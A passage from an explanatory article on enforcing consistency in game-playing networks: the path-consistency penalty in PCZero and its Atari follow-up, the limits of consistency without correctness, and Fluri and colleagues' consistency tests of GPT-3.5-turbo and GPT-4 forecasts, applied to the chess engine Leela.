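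If five successive positions have values of 0.30, 0.34, 0.10, 0.32 and 0.34 from White's side, their average is 0.28. The penalty before weighting is 0.0324 for the third position and at most 0.0036 for each of the others, so training mainly pushes up the 0.10. Averaging over a window can also catch slow drift that comparing consecutive positions misses. If the value rises steadily from 0 to 0.40, the first and last positions each differ by 0.20 from the line's average.

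Zhao and colleagues tested the method in Hex, Othello and Gomoku. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, PCZero won 94.1% of its games against MoHex 2.0, the 2015 Computer Olympiad champion. AlphaZero won 84.3% against the same opponent, which works out to a difference of about 190 Elo points. PCZero needed 900,000 games of self-play.

Its value estimates fitted the training games less closely than AlphaZero's but were much more accurate on new ones. AlphaZero's values also became steadier along the best line as it trained, without any penalty. This suggests that steadiness is partly a by-product of good evaluation, and that the penalty helps a network achieve it with fewer games.

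No published study appears to have tried path consistency in chess. It would add work during training but none during play. The most likely benefit for Leela would be fewer contradictions between the network's outputs before and after a move, though the small gaps that come from averaging over the opponent's replies would remain.

The penalty could also do harm if the line used in training isn't the best one. Self-play includes deliberately random moves, and the value should change after a blunder. In a 2023 follow-up, *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games*, Zhao, Tu and Xu gave less weight to positions further along the line, because these are less likely to be part of the best line. On 26 Atari video games, their program averaged 198% of human performance, against 194% for the best earlier program, with a quarter of the computation.

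### Consistent and still wrong

A network that gave every position a value of 0 would have no path-consistency penalty. Training avoids this solution only because the rest of the loss compares values with game results. Zhao and colleagues proved that a search guided by path-consistent values finds the best line if it runs long enough, but they assumed that positions on that line have higher values than other positions do on average. The all-zero network violates this assumption, so consistency helps only if the values already contain some correct information about which moves are better.

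Consistent errors can be detected when exact answers are available. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with perfect play in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game where players take bites from a rectangular grid. The standard program remained far from perfect play. A version with an extra training term played perfectly throughout a full game of Chomp on a 10×11 board, but not on a 9×10 board or in Connect Four.

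Developers might still hope that enforcing one rule would improve a model generally, and so reduce violations of rules they never thought to test. Fluri and colleagues examined this with two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which they asked for the probabilities of future events. They used three checks:

- Negation: the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1.
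- Paraphrasing: different wordings of a question must get the same answer.
- Bayes' rule: for two events A and B, P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A).

They then tried two prompts that resemble canonical inputs. With the first, the model had to write down the opposite question and then answer both together, so that a question and its negation would lead to the same pair of questions. With the second, it had to restate the question in a standard wording and answer that. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

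| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrasing | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The negation prompt cut GPT-4's negation failures by almost three-quarters, but GPT-4 failed the other two checks more often. It had only about five more failures among 104 paraphrased questions and five more among 51 tests of Bayes' rule, so the increases may be due to chance. Still, they give no sign that the improvement spread to those checks. GPT-3.5-turbo's results are more mixed, since both prompts reduced its failures on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues call the experiment "a small bit of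 evidence" that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the rest.

The paraphrase prompt didn't fix the inconsistency it targeted, partly because the models failed to convert different wordings of a question into the same standard wording. A chess program can compute a standard orientation exactly, so canonical inputs should work much better for Leela. But they would fix only the symmetry that the programmers specified, and passing that check would no longer be evidence of how well Leela evaluates positions. Developers would need to test that with checks they had not built into the engine or its training.
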